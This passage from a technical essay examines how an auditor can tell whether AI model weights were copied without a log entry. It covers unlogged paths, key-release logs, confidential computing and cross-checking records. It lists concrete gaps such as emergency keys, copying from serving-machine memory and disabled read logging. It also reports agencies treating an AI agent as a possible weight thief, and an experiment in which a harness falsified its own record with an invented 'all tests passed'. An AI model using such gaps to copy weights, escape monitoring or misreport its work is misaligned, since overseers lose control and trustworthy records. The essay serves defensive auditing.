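RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as a separate attack vector and warns that such copies can let a thief get the weights even if security is otherwise comprehensive. But companies also need backups, and in a separate list of security controls, RAND recommends making them regularly and storing them in secure locations. It also recommends a central inventory of models in production, which would at least help an auditor find copies. None of the controls listed for weights requires a log of who reads the weights.

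### Reading storage beneath the logging software

On disk, a weight file is a series of blocks. When a user requests the file, the storage software finds those blocks and logs the request. Administrators of the storage servers, people who run the software's virtual machines, and technicians with physical access to the disk may be able to read the blocks directly, without making a request that the software would log.

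Encryption limits what storage administrators can learn by copying blocks. If a separate system holds the keys, the blocks cannot be read without one, and that system can log each time it releases a key. Such an entry contains less than one for a file read. It shows which account obtained a key and when, but not which files the account decrypted or how many copies it made. If the storage servers keep the key in memory for normal operation, their administrators may not have to request it.

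Experts told RAND that even well-protected systems may have "break glass" access, which lets certain people reach sensitive information in an emergency, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys. These people may work in operations, the legal department or law enforcement. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many defences and some of the departments that have it are not technically skilled. Emergency access is also hard to log reliably because it has to work when other systems are down, and the logging service may be one of them.

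An administrator may be able to turn logging off, as someone did at DigiNotar for eight hours. If turning it off leaves an entry, that entry may matter more to the auditor than the entries for any earlier reads.

### Reads that a logging service leaves out by default

A read can go through the right software and still leave no entry because nobody enabled logging for it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, has a storage service called S3, in which customers keep files in containers called buckets. Another AWS service, CloudTrail, logs account activity, which it separates into management events, such as creating a bucket, and data events, such as reading a file in one. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* explains that, for one type of bucket, CloudTrail logs actions on the bucket itself by default. AWS's instructions for logging data events state that CloudTrail does not log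 them by default, that logging them costs extra, and that there are often very many of them.

By default, CloudTrail records who creates an S3 bucket but not who reads the objects in it. A company that stores its weights in S3 and keeps the default settings would have no CloudTrail record of who read them. It could put every CloudTrail entry into a Merkle tree, and the proofs would still verify even if someone had read the weights a thousand times.

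AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event* explains why a customer who had enabled logging for file operations still could not see any. CloudTrail's Event history page never displays data events, which include these operations, so the customer has to query the stored logs. An auditor who checked only Event history would find no reads of the weights whether logging was on or off, and could easily conclude that no one had read them.

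Administrators also have to choose which data events to log. AWS's *Logging data events* gives each kind of resource its own type, and lists operations on stored files separately from activity on access points, which are another way to reach data in S3. For most types, administrators have to use the more advanced of two selection methods. Some events have not been available to select. In an older copy of its S3 events page for its China regions, AWS says that CloudTrail does not support logging file reads for the S3 Express One Zone storage class.

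Security checklists cover the main gap. Tenable's *Ensure that object-level logging for read events is enabled for S3 buckets*, an item from a since-replaced version of a checklist for cloud accounts, recommends turning this logging on. The auditor can do the same check by asking for the logging settings before she asks for the log. She also needs to know whether the settings stayed the same throughout March, because settings that are correct on the day of her visit may have been wrong in the weeks before.

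Log coverage can also depend on price. Before Chinese hackers got into email accounts of US organisations in 2023, some of Microsoft's cloud logs were available only to customers with premium accounts. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that these logs might have revealed the intrusion earlier. Microsoft responded by giving more customers access to them and raising the default retention period from 90 to 180 days. An auditor who looks for entries after that period may still find that they have expired.

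### Entries lost on the way to the log

In September 2024 the software that collects Microsoft's cloud logs failed. Help Net Security reports that a fix for another part of the logging system triggered a bug in the programs that upload entries from Microsoft's servers to a central platform. Some of these programs stopped uploading properly at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and Microsoft noticed on 5 September. Two weeks later it began restarting the programs or the servers periodically as a workaround, but this only partly worked, and some of the data could not be recovered. A notice to customers that Business Insider saw dated the problem from 2 to 19 September.

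The missing entries included sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and alerts from Sentinel, which customers use to detect intrusions. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had fixed the problem by undoing a change to the service and had informed every affected customer. Microsoft also said the failure was unrelated to a security breach.

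Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* quotes Microsoft as saying that the bug affected only the collection of log entries and did not interrupt any customer's service. People could therefore keep using the services while entries about their activity were lost. If the company's access log had depended on similar log-collection software, its storage servers would have kept releasing weight files for two weeks while only some of the reads reached the log.

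Sequence numbers and heartbeats detect this kind of failure well if each collection program has its own. A single heartbeat for the whole platform would have been less useful because most of the system was still working.

The company could also make its storage software refuse to release weights whenever it cannot record the read. This would have turned the September failure into an outage, a serious problem for a company whose customers expect the model to be available at all times. US agencies recommend a similar precaution for AI agents, programs in which a model acts with little supervision. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers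 to have a shutdown policy for cases where monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, and to confirm that logging works before restarting the agents.

### Theft with a valid account, and imitation

Theft through an account that has permission to read the weights is easy to confuse with unlogged copying, but it does leave an entry. The thief may be an employee, or may have tricked one into giving up a password. Either way, the read goes through the storage software, which logs it correctly. If the serving system's account reads the file 500 times a day, the theft is the 501st read, and nobody recognises it as theft. A Merkle tree is useful here because it stops the thief from removing the entry unnoticed, so a later investigation can rely on the entry.

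The second kind is imitation. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* describes distillation as training one model on the outputs of another, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly accused Chinese companies of doing this to their models. The imitator gets the outputs by sending prompts and never has the original weights, so a log of access to weights should contain no trace of the distillation. The relevant record is the log of customers' prompts.

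Account theft and imitation of the model can occur in one attack. RAND gives the example of an attacker who takes over an employee's account and uses it to reset the counters that limit how much a customer can query the model. The attacker can then query the model enough to imitate it, without anyone reading the weights.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories and introduced the security levels that later work on protecting weights uses. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts said unpublished cases existed, or if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely. The experts also estimated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to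 the best-resourced state operations.

One category, "bypassing primary security system altogether", contains three vectors that correspond closely to the gaps described above: faulty configuration, additional copies, and alternative ways in. Others that may leave nothing in an access log include physical access to the machines, signals that leak from hardware, and suppliers who hold sensitive information. But RAND sorted the vectors by how an attacker gets in, so the list doesn't show which attacks would go unlogged. For example, a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password uses one of the 38 vectors and may still leave an ordinary log entry.

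The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional attackers who are not making a special effort. SL3 adds organised criminals and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state groups, and SL5 most of their top-priority operations. RAND first asks for "logging of all sensitive interactions" at SL2, but the threat model for that level leaves out insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks there. A company could therefore meet SL2 with a log that its own administrators know how to avoid.

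RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the third level into a standard with 262 controls adapted from a general NIST catalogue. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them for companies to implement in six to 12 months. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard for the top level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings for running models at SL5, with network links that carry data in only one direction.

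### Which controls protect entries and which widen coverage

The 2024 report gives the measures for each level in short lists. Those that concern logging or the number of copies do four different jobs, which RAND does not separate:

| Job | Measures and the level at which RAND introduces them |
|---|---|
| Protect existing entries | Hardware protection for monitoring logs (SL4) |
| Record more events | Access log or audit trail (SL1); logging of all sensitive interactions (SL2); monitoring of weight copies across the network (SL2); logging of all physical access (SL4) |
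| Leave fewer routes to cover | Weights only on servers, not on local devices (SL2); central weight storage on dedicated devices (SL3); a copy-resistant interface for all users (SL3); no use of the model that bypasses monitoring (SL3); a completely isolated network (SL5); no alternative way to recover keys (SL5) |
| Examine entries | Manual monitoring and automatic anomaly detection (SL3); alerts based on the monitoring logs (SL4) |

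Only one of these measures, protected hardware, secures entries that already exist, and it first appears at SL4. It is supposed to prevent changes, whereas a Merkle tree with outside witnesses reveals them. Most of the other measures help ensure that every copy is logged, and most of those work by removing ways to copy weights without leaving an entry. RAND describes centralising all copies on a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls. In the example of the 233 places, deleting the 200 cached copies would improve the log's coverage more than any change to its format.

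NIST's catalogue, from which RAND adapted the SL3 controls, also treats altered records and missing records as separate problems. One control requires an organisation to decide which events to log, and another requires its systems to generate those records. A third protects stored records from alteration, and a fourth covers what to do when logging fails. A company that adopted only the third would protect its stored records, as a Merkle tree does, but nothing would ensure that events were recorded.

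RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to its weights to something like the low tens. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure otherwise, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. The disagreement matters less if people use the weights through a restrictive interface, because they can then work with the model without being able to copy its weights.

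### Developers' commitments on logging

Anthropic's public commitments show how little an outsider can learn about a developer's logging. The company's first safety policy required it to avoid uses of a model that could bypass monitoring, a measure that RAND later included in SL3. A revised policy, which applied in 2025, required more broadly that Anthropic's measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". When Anthropic first applied this standard, in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls and gave two-person authorisation for access to weights as an example.

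Two-person authorisation makes theft harder for a lone insider, and each approval can produce a second record of the access. But these statements do not specify which reads leave an entry, whether the log covers backups and serving machines, or what happens when logging fails. An outside auditor would need to know all three. She would also need to know what an authorisation permits, because permission to use the weights does not necessarily include permission to move them to a new machine or to work on them where no logging is running.

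In their October 2026 practices, the US agencies also treat the model itself as a possible thief. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they single out two channels for developers to restrict: copying model weights and running a model without monitoring. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If they are right, a company cannot assume that a gap in its logging will stay harmless because few employees know about it.

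### What each path leaves in the log

The table assumes that the company stores its access log in a Merkle tree and that outsiders hold recent checkpoints. "Entry" means what a typical system might record, since actual entries depend on how the company has configured its system.

| Path | Entry it leaves | Would a Merkle proof help? |
|---|---|---|
| Main storage, with a valid account | Account, file, time and operation | Yes, it shows that nobody has changed or removed the entry, but not that the read was theft |
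| Main storage, with read logging off | None for the read | No |
| Main storage, with the entry lost before it reaches the log | None in the log | No |
| Memory of a serving machine | Only the earlier, legitimate load | Only for the load |
| Cached file on a serving machine | The first read from main storage; later reads only if the machine logs them | Only for entries that reach the log |
| Snapshot or backup | Creation of the snapshot, or a read by the backup account | Only for those entries, not for reads of a restored copy elsewhere |
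| Retired disk | Perhaps an inventory record | Only if the company also logs its inventory |
| Storage beneath the logging software | None for the read; perhaps one for the release of a key | Only for the key entry |
| Partner's cloud | The transfer to the partner; later reads only in the partner's log | For the transfer; for later reads only if the partner's log has proofs too |
| Imitation through outputs | Prompts in the customer log, but no read of the weights | Only for the prompts, if that log has proofs too |

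## Making access to the weights depend on a log entry

Anyone who steals an unencrypted backup, cached file or retired disk can read the weights on it. The company can encrypt every stored copy and release the decryption key only to a machine whose request is already in the log. A thief would then have to leave a log entry before reading a stored copy.

### Complete mediation

The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and asked a panel of specialists how to do this safely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the panel's view that computer security is a matter of completeness, not degree, because a malicious user needs only one unchecked path. The panel also had little faith in testing. Every expert team it knew of that had tried to break into a system had succeeded,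 but even a failed attempt would not have shown that the system was secure. Similarly, an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a log has not shown that the system is secure.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component through which every access has to pass. Unauthorized people must not be able to change it, and it must be open to inspection so that people can establish whether it works. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the first requirement a general design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They explicitly included start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a company is most likely to overlook a path to its weights. They also wanted the checking point to be as simple as possible, because a mistake that opens an extra path doesn't show up in normal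 use, when users aren't trying to get round the controls.

Complete mediation controls access but does not by itself produce records. For a complete log, the checking point must also write an entry before it grants each access. If it grants access first and then crashes, someone can read the weights without leaving an entry. When the entry is written first, a crash can leave a record of a read that never took place, which may waste an auditor's time but doesn't hide a read from her.

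If no access can avoid the checking point, and none can happen before its entry is logged, then every access has an entry. To establish the first condition, the auditor has to examine the checking point and anything else that could give access to the weights. With ordinary files, that includes every backup program and every disk. Encryption leaves her less to examine, because nobody can read terabytes of encrypted weights without the key, which may be only 32 bytes long, and the company can keep that key in one place.

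### Releasing the key after a witnessed entry

Suppose the company stores its weights only in encrypted form and gives the key to a separate key service. When a serving machine starts, it has to do the following:

```
1  key service -> machine      a random number
2  machine                     makes a temporary key pair; its hardware signs
                               the software's hash, the new public key and
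                               the random number
3  machine     -> log          request: model, machine, account and the
                               signed statement from step 2
4  log         -> witnesses    new checkpoint, with a consistency proof
5  machine     -> key service  request, inclusion proof, witnessed checkpoint
                               and consistency proof
6  key service                 checks all of these and stores the new root
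7  key service -> machine      the weights' key, encrypted so that only the
                               temporary private key can open it
```

The random number makes each entry valid for only one key release. Without it, a machine could reuse the same proof every week for a year, and the log would contain a single entry for all those releases. The temporary key pair ensures that only the machine named in the entry can use the reply.

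The consistency proof starts from the last root that the key service accepted, so the company cannot remove an entry after obtaining the key. The witnesses' signatures make it hard for the company to show the key service one branch of the log and the auditor another. They also protect the key service after an administrator restores it from an old backup, when it holds an old root and would otherwise accept any branch that extends that root.

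The signed statement in step 2 is an attestation, the same kind of evidence that an iPhone requires from Apple's servers. The key service compares the software's hash with a list of approved programs. An administrator who can edit that list could approve a program that writes the decrypted weights to a disk. The log entry would include that program's hash, so the auditor could ask what the program does, but by then someone might have taken the weights.

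In the earlier example, the full weights were stored in 233 places, counting replicas, snapshots and cached files. If every copy is encrypted, a thief who takes one can't use it without the key. The same is true of someone who gets hold of a retired disk or reads blocks beneath the storage software. This arrangement can also cover a partner's cloud if the partner's machines have to get the key from the same service. The company no longer depends on having enabled read logging for every kind of storage, because reading an encrypted file reveals nothing about the weights.

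Requiring a log entry for access works only for copies of the weights that the company encrypted from the start. Encrypting a file today doesn't protect last month's unencrypted backup, so the company has to find and delete all the older readable copies. The training program must encrypt each copy it saves, and the serving machines must keep their cached files encrypted. During training, the weights are still readable in the accelerators' memory for weeks before the first serving machine requests a key.

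The auditor also has to trust several parties. Anyone who controls the key service, or has a backup of its key, can read the weights without creating a log entry. The manufacturer of the attesting hardware could vouch for a machine that doesn't exist. And the company produced the weights, so it could have kept a readable copy outside the key service's control. That last possibility matters little to the company's own security team, which wants to catch intruders and dishonest employees, but a great deal to an auditor who suspects the company.

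### Accountable decryption

Researchers had worked out the core of this design for other kinds of secret. Ryan (2017) begins *Making Decryption Accountable* with a compromise from his teenage years. When he went out, he left his parents a sealed envelope that said where he was going. They could open it if he failed to return, and if he came home on time, he could see that they had not opened it. An encrypted file has no such seal, so if someone holds both the file and the key, nobody else can tell whether that person has decrypted it.

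Ryan therefore puts the key inside a hardware device that never releases it. The device decrypts a file only if it receives proof that the request is in an append-only log and that this log extends the last version it checked. The log's operator does not have to be honest, because the device checks both proofs itself.

Such a device receives only what its owner gives it, so it cannot reliably compare checkpoints with other readers, and the owner might feed it a separate branch of the log. To let users detect this, Ryan gives the device a second function. It accepts a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the date together with that day's closing figure from a stock exchange, and signs that value along with its current root. Users can then check whether the device follows the same log as they do. An auditor of weights could send the key service a random number on each visit and ask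 for the same kind of signature. If the company refuses, or denies her access to the log, she should assume that the arrangement has failed, as Ryan advises his users to do.

Log entries can reveal more or less about what was decrypted. In one of Ryan's examples, each entry contains a hash of the encrypted file, so the file's owner can tell that someone has decrypted it. In another, users can count the decryptions but cannot link them to particular files. A company that wants to hide which models it is running might prefer the second kind, but the auditor could then no longer ask about a particular model.

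Ryan's paper presents a design without measurements and leaves open who should make the device, though he suggests a coalition of companies from several countries that all have reputations to protect. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), including Ryan, later built a full system in *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*. With 300,000 entries in the log, decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds, and the system could identify a misbehaving decryptor within 69 milliseconds. Both times are far shorter than the minutes a machine needs to fetch a terabyte of weights. However, Li and colleagues claim detection only with "non-negligible probability", so some misuse may go undetected.

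A single device also gives an intruder only one target to compromise. In the version that Cheval and colleagues analysed, several trustees each hold a share of the key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt. If the scheme needs three of five trustees, an intruder who controls two cannot decrypt anything. A trustee can be a simple program or chip, since it stores only its key share, a signing key and the last root it received. Cheval and colleagues suggest that reputable charities and foundations could run some of the trustees.

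They used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that if an honest person encrypts a secret and somebody else later learns it, the log contains a request to decrypt that secret. This holds if the person who encrypted the secret can read the log and its proofs verify. The result assumes that the trustees follow the rules but assumes nothing about the log's operator.

This result assumes that whoever encrypts the data is honest, and for model weights that is the company. The theorem therefore protects a company that encrypted its weights properly and kept no other copy, but it gives an auditor no assurance about a company that didn't.

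### Keypad and the cost of asking for keys

*Keypad* (Geambasu, John and colleagues, 2011) applied the same idea to lost laptops and USB sticks. A hospital that loses an encrypted laptop may not know whether the finder got past the encryption, perhaps with a password written on a sticky note. Keypad encrypts each file with its own key and keeps the keys on a remote server. Whenever a program opens a file, the server writes a durable log entry before sending the key. The owner can later see which files somebody opened after the loss, and can tell the server to stop releasing keys. This works even if a thief removes the disk and reads it with other tools.

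Asking the server before every operation would be slow, so Keypad keeps each key in memory for a short time, normally 100 seconds. When the researchers used it to compile the Apache web server, only 486 of the 75,744 reads and writes needed the server. With a further optimisation that fetched related keys in advance, Keypad took 2.8 percent longer on a local network than the encrypted file system it was built on. On a simulated mobile connection with a 300-millisecond delay, it took about 2.7 times as long, even with all the main optimisations.

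Keeping keys in memory weakens the record, because a thief who grabs a running laptop may be able to extract the keys it holds and read those files without creating a new entry. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. During a 12-day trial by one of the researchers, the laptop held 38 keys on average. Geambasu and colleagues therefore say the owner must also treat as exposed every file whose key the server released in the 100 seconds before the loss. Fetching keys in advance also adds entries for files that nobody opened. In three imagined thefts, such files accounted for 3 of 30 keys, 6 of 67, and none of 12.

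Keypad has a narrower purpose than an access log for weights. It assumes that the owner notices the loss of the laptop, and it does not address malicious software that runs while the owner still has it. It also does not track file contents that a program has already loaded into memory. These limits are reasonable for a stolen laptop. But a serving machine stays in the company's building and keeps the weights in memory all week, so the cases Keypad excludes are the important ones for weights.

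### Why a login is easier to log than a model

*Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes larch, a system that logs every login to a person's online accounts. Larch splits each login secret between the user's device and a log service, so neither can log in alone. An attacker who takes over the device still needs the log service, which takes part only after it receives a valid encrypted record of the login. The device has to prove that the record names the right website without revealing that name to the log service. Websites don't need to change anything.

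Dauterman and colleagues tested three kinds of login on a prototype with one log server:

| Login method | Time per login | Log service's computing cost for 10 million logins |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO2, in which the device signs a fresh challenge | 150 ms | $19 to $38 |
| One-time codes from an app | 91 ms, after 1.23 s of preparation | $163 to $326 |
| Passwords | 74 ms | $2.50 to $5 |

The one-time codes would also cost the service about $18,000 to $32,000 in network traffic. For the other two methods, traffic costs almost nothing.

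The three methods differ in what an attacker can reuse after logging in. With FIDO2, each login needs a new signature, which the device cannot produce without the log service. With a password, the device has to reconstruct the whole password to send it. An attacker who controls the device therefore learns the password and can reuse it from anywhere, so larch guarantees a record only of the attacker's first login to that website. Dauterman and colleagues argue that this record is still useful because a victim mostly wants to know whether the attacker got into an account at all.

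Decrypted weights are like the password in that the key service has to take part only once, and whoever then has the weights can use them as often as they like. To make weights behave like a FIDO2 key, the company would have to split the model's computation between the serving machine and the service, so that neither held the full weights. Larch does something similar for one-time codes, where two parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. A single code took 65 mebibytes of traffic. A large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces, so this technique is far from practical for it.

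### What 52,000 entries leave out

Suppose 1,000 machines each load the weights once a week, and each key request adds one entry to the log. The log would gain 52,000 entries a year and take almost six years to reach the 300,000 that Li and colleagues tested, so its size is no obstacle.

Suppose an intruder takes over one of these machines two days after it loaded the weights and copies them from its memory. The weights are already decrypted, so copying them does not require another key release. At the end of the year, the log still has 52,000 entries, each with a valid proof and each for a legitimate load. It includes every key release but has no entry for the copying.

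More frequent requests would not solve this. Keypad requires a new key entry when a file stays in use beyond the 100 seconds, and the company could make each machine renew its permission every hour. That would produce 8.76 million entries a year and a fairly precise record of which machines held the weights and when. But a thief may finish copying the weights between two renewals, and even a copy that took several hours would add only the usual renewal entries.

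Another approach is to encrypt sensitive data in memory whenever a program isn't using it. Columbia University describes a mobile operating system that does this, CleanOS, which came from a project that followed Keypad. The approach suits an email app that is idle most of the day, but a busy serving machine uses its weights constantly, so it would seldom have a chance to encrypt them.

The release log is still useful after a break-in. If the company learns that someone controlled a machine from Tuesday to Thursday, it can check whether that machine had received the key. If it had, the company should assume the weights were stolen, just as a Keypad user must treat every recently opened file as exposed. If it had not, and no other machine was involved, the intruder could get only encrypted files. An entry from an unfamiliar machine, or for a model that nobody meant to run there, is also a clear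 warning. This makes the release log more useful than one that shows a service account reading a file 500 times a day.

### Confidential computing

Saltzer and Schroeder described control over information after its release as "putting strings on information". In 1975 few computer systems attempted it, and the existing mechanisms were incomplete. Confidential computing now attempts it for data in memory. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and encrypts the program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data.

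The signed attestation statement in step 2 can include whether the machine is running in this protected mode, and the key service can refuse any machine that isn't. The log entry then records that the weights went to a machine whose administrators could not simply read its memory. This rules out many possible thieves, including most of the staff who maintain the servers.

For AI, the accelerators need protection as well as the main processor, because they hold the weights most of the time. Each accelerator needs its own hardware identity to attest to its state, and it must be able to block the host computer's access to its memory. When a model runs on several accelerators, the links between them also need encryption. Data is unencrypted in parts of the accelerator during computation, so those parts need protection against tampering.

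Commercial accelerators in 2026 provide these features to varying degrees, but gaps remain for a company that wants to withstand the most capable states. Published physical attacks have also weakened the guarantees of confidential computing. Apple's extension to NVIDIA servers shows that large companies are still willing to rely on attested hardware. Thiergart and colleagues aim for SL5, the level meant for attacks by the most capable states, by 2028 or 2029. The first version of their standard has 43 controls and focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead.

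Even if the hardware works as intended, the approved program can read the weights, since it has to compute with them. A debugging function in that program may write them to a file. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in the program and take control after the machine has attested. The log then has the correct hash for the approved software, but that software is no longer what is running. The auditor therefore has to check what the approved program can send out of the machine. That is manageable for a small program with one narrow output, but software that serves a large model is rarely small, and this is probably the weakest point of the scheme.

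### When the log is unavailable

If the log or too many of its witnesses stop working, the key service must either refuse to release the key (fail closed) or release it without a log entry (fail open).

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours refusal. If a system grants access only under stated conditions, a mistake usually blocks somebody, who complains, so the company finds it quickly, whereas a mistake in a system that allows access by default may go unnoticed for a long time. The obvious attack on a system that fails open is to disrupt the log and then request the key, which leaves the company with an outage to investigate and no entry. Geambasu and colleagues likewise argue that, for highly sensitive data, users would rather lose access than risk an unrecorded disclosure.

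Failing closed is less disruptive for key releases than for ordinary file reads, though a company with paying customers may see this differently. Machines that have already loaded the weights can continue to serve customers. If 1,000 machines reload evenly over a week, about six need the key in any hour, so a four-hour failure of the log would hold up about 24 machines, or 2.4 percent. Hourly renewals would remove most of this advantage, because the same failure would stop every machine within an hour.

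A power failure that restarts all the machines together would cause the most trouble. They would all need the key at once, and the same failure may have taken down the log. If the company has never practised recovering from this, somebody will probably be tempted to switch the check off during the emergency.

Using several independent logs reduces the risk. Dauterman and colleagues describe how a user can enrol with n logs and require t of them to take part in each login. The user can then log in while any t logs are working, and needs n − t + 1 of them for a full audit. If the company used three logs and required two for each request, the key service could keep working when one log failed. The auditor could rely on any two logs, because at least one of them must have received each request. If the company required only one log, the service could keep working after two failures, but the auditor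 would have to read all three logs.

When a laptop has no connection, Keypad relies on a phone that travels with it. The phone holds recently used keys, records each access locally, and uploads the records later. If a thief takes both devices, the owner has to count more files as exposed. A data centre could keep a similar local recorder for outages, but until the connection returned, the records would have no outside witnesses and whoever controlled the recorder could rewrite them.

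### Emergency access

The key service can fail permanently. If it held the only copy of the key, the company would lose every encrypted copy of a model that may have been very expensive to train. Most companies will therefore want to keep an emergency key outside the service, and anyone with that key could decrypt the weights without creating a log entry.

Larch has the same weakness. On websites that support FIDO2, a user can register a backup hardware key that works without the log service, in case the service goes down or refuses to cooperate. But a thief with the backup key can log in as the user without leaving a record in larch. Complete mediation covers recovery as well as normal operation, so when such a key exists, the log is complete only for periods when nobody used it.

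The company can make misuse harder by dividing the emergency key. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys where feasible, as bank safe-deposit boxes do, so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to compromise what they protect. The company could split its key among five people in different departments and require any three of them to combine their parts. Three people who agree to steal the weights could still do so without creating a log entry. Requiring a fourth would make both theft and recovery harder.

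Physical seals can supply a record where the log cannot. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, where a thief can get the papers only by damaging the cabinet, which the next user will notice. They add that computer systems rarely use this approach, since a clever attacker can undo logical damage and erase the stored records of tampering. If the company keeps the parts of an emergency key offline in numbered, sealed bags, anyone who takes out a part has to visibly damage its bag. The auditor has to inspect the bags herself, and she needs some assurance that nobody copied the parts before sealing them.

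Once someone has opened the bags, a new key protects only future copies. The old key still decrypts every backup made under it, and anyone who wrote it down during the emergency can use it years later on a discarded disk. The company would have to destroy all those backups, or re-encrypt them and erase the old versions, before it could again say that every readable copy begins with a log entry. RAND requires that there be no alternative way to recover keys only at SL5. A company below that level will usually accept the risk of an unlogged recovery, and should tell the auditor who holds the parts and when somebody last used them.

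## Checking a log against records its writer does not control

Someone can obtain the weights without adding an entry to the company's log by using an emergency key, copying them from a serving machine's memory or finding a forgotten unencrypted backup. The auditor may still learn of the copy if it left a trace elsewhere, such as in a network router's traffic figures. She needs a second record, kept by a party that the log's writer does not control.

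### Comparing two records entry by entry

Suppose the storage device keeps its own list of reads, and the people who run the access log cannot change it. For March, both records contain nine reads, but only eight of them match:

```
access log        a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h     x
device's list     a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h  k
```

If the auditor starts from the device's list and looks up each read in the log, she finds no entry for k, which is an omission. If she starts from the log and looks up each entry in the device's list, she finds no match for x, which may be an invention. Each check finds only one of these problems, and comparing the totals finds neither. Financial auditors work in the same two directions when they test for completeness and occurrence.

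A mismatch still needs an explanation. If the storage software writes its entry before it releases a file, x may record a read that then failed. The entry for k may be late. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a late entry fills the gap but does not undo the missed deadline. An entry may also be missing because it arrived on time but has since expired.

The auditor also needs a way to match entries across logs. In Zhao's invented email case, the agent's log entry for one message lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Nobody can tell whether the message was approved, so Zhao leaves the verdict open and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. A company that wants to compare its records later has to make every system record the same identifier for each request from the start.

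### PeerReview

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built this comparison into every message that the machines in a network exchange. Each machine keeps its own hash-chained log of what it sends and receives. If a storage machine sends a weight file to a serving machine, the exchange works like this:

```
1  storage -> server    the file, with a signed commitment to the
                        storage machine's entry "sent this file"
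2  server               checks the commitment and logs "received this file",
                        with the commitment inside the entry
3  server  -> storage   an acknowledgement, with a signed commitment
                        to the server's entry
```

A commitment is a signature over the entry's sequence number and the hash of the chain up to that point. After step 3, each machine can prove to anyone that the other logged the transfer. The server cannot invent a receipt, because it would need a commitment from the supposed sender.

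The server, like every other machine, has several machines assigned to check it. The paper calls them witnesses, but unlike the witnesses of a transparency log, they read the entries. They collect the server's commitments from every machine it has dealt with, then ask the server for the part of its log that these commitments cover. If the server has deleted an entry or kept two versions of its log, at least one commitment will not match the log it hands over. The witnesses also run a reference copy of the server's software on the logged inputs and compare the results with the logged outputs. This comparison works only for software that always produces the same output from the same input.

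If the server never acknowledges the file, the storage machine reports the missing acknowledgment to the server's checkers, and the server remains under suspicion until it answers. Guaranteeing that every detectable fault is found requires a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of machines, which limits the system to hundreds of machines. If the designers accept a small chance of missing a fault, the traffic grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines, and much larger networks become practical.

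Two faulty machines can still exchange a message and both leave it out of their logs. Haeberlen and colleagues call a fault "of little practical relevance" if no correct machine can observe it, because the faulty machines then behave towards everyone else as if they were correct. This is reasonable for a file system, whose users care whether they get the right files, but not for stolen weights. A thief can run his copy for years without sending anything to the company's machines and still harm the company.

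### Twenty-eight false records with a valid hash chain

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents that write code to test what a second record adds when the first one is false. A program called a harness runs the agent. It passes messages to the model, carries out the commands the model requests (its tool calls), and records what happened. Anyone who investigates the run later usually has only the harness's record. The study appeared in September 2026, and a revised version added runs dated that November.

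In one experiment, a harness called aider kept a hash chain over its own record and was made to falsify that record in 28 runs. In 14 of them it left out a reply from the model. In the other 14 it added a statement that all the tests had passed, which the model had never made. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed the hashes from whatever it had written. Zhao cites this experiment as evidence of the limits of signed logs.

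The researchers also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself writes that log, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the last one partial credit. Human reviewers did not check this property, and on a sample of other properties they agreed with the model slightly less often than the researchers had required in advance.

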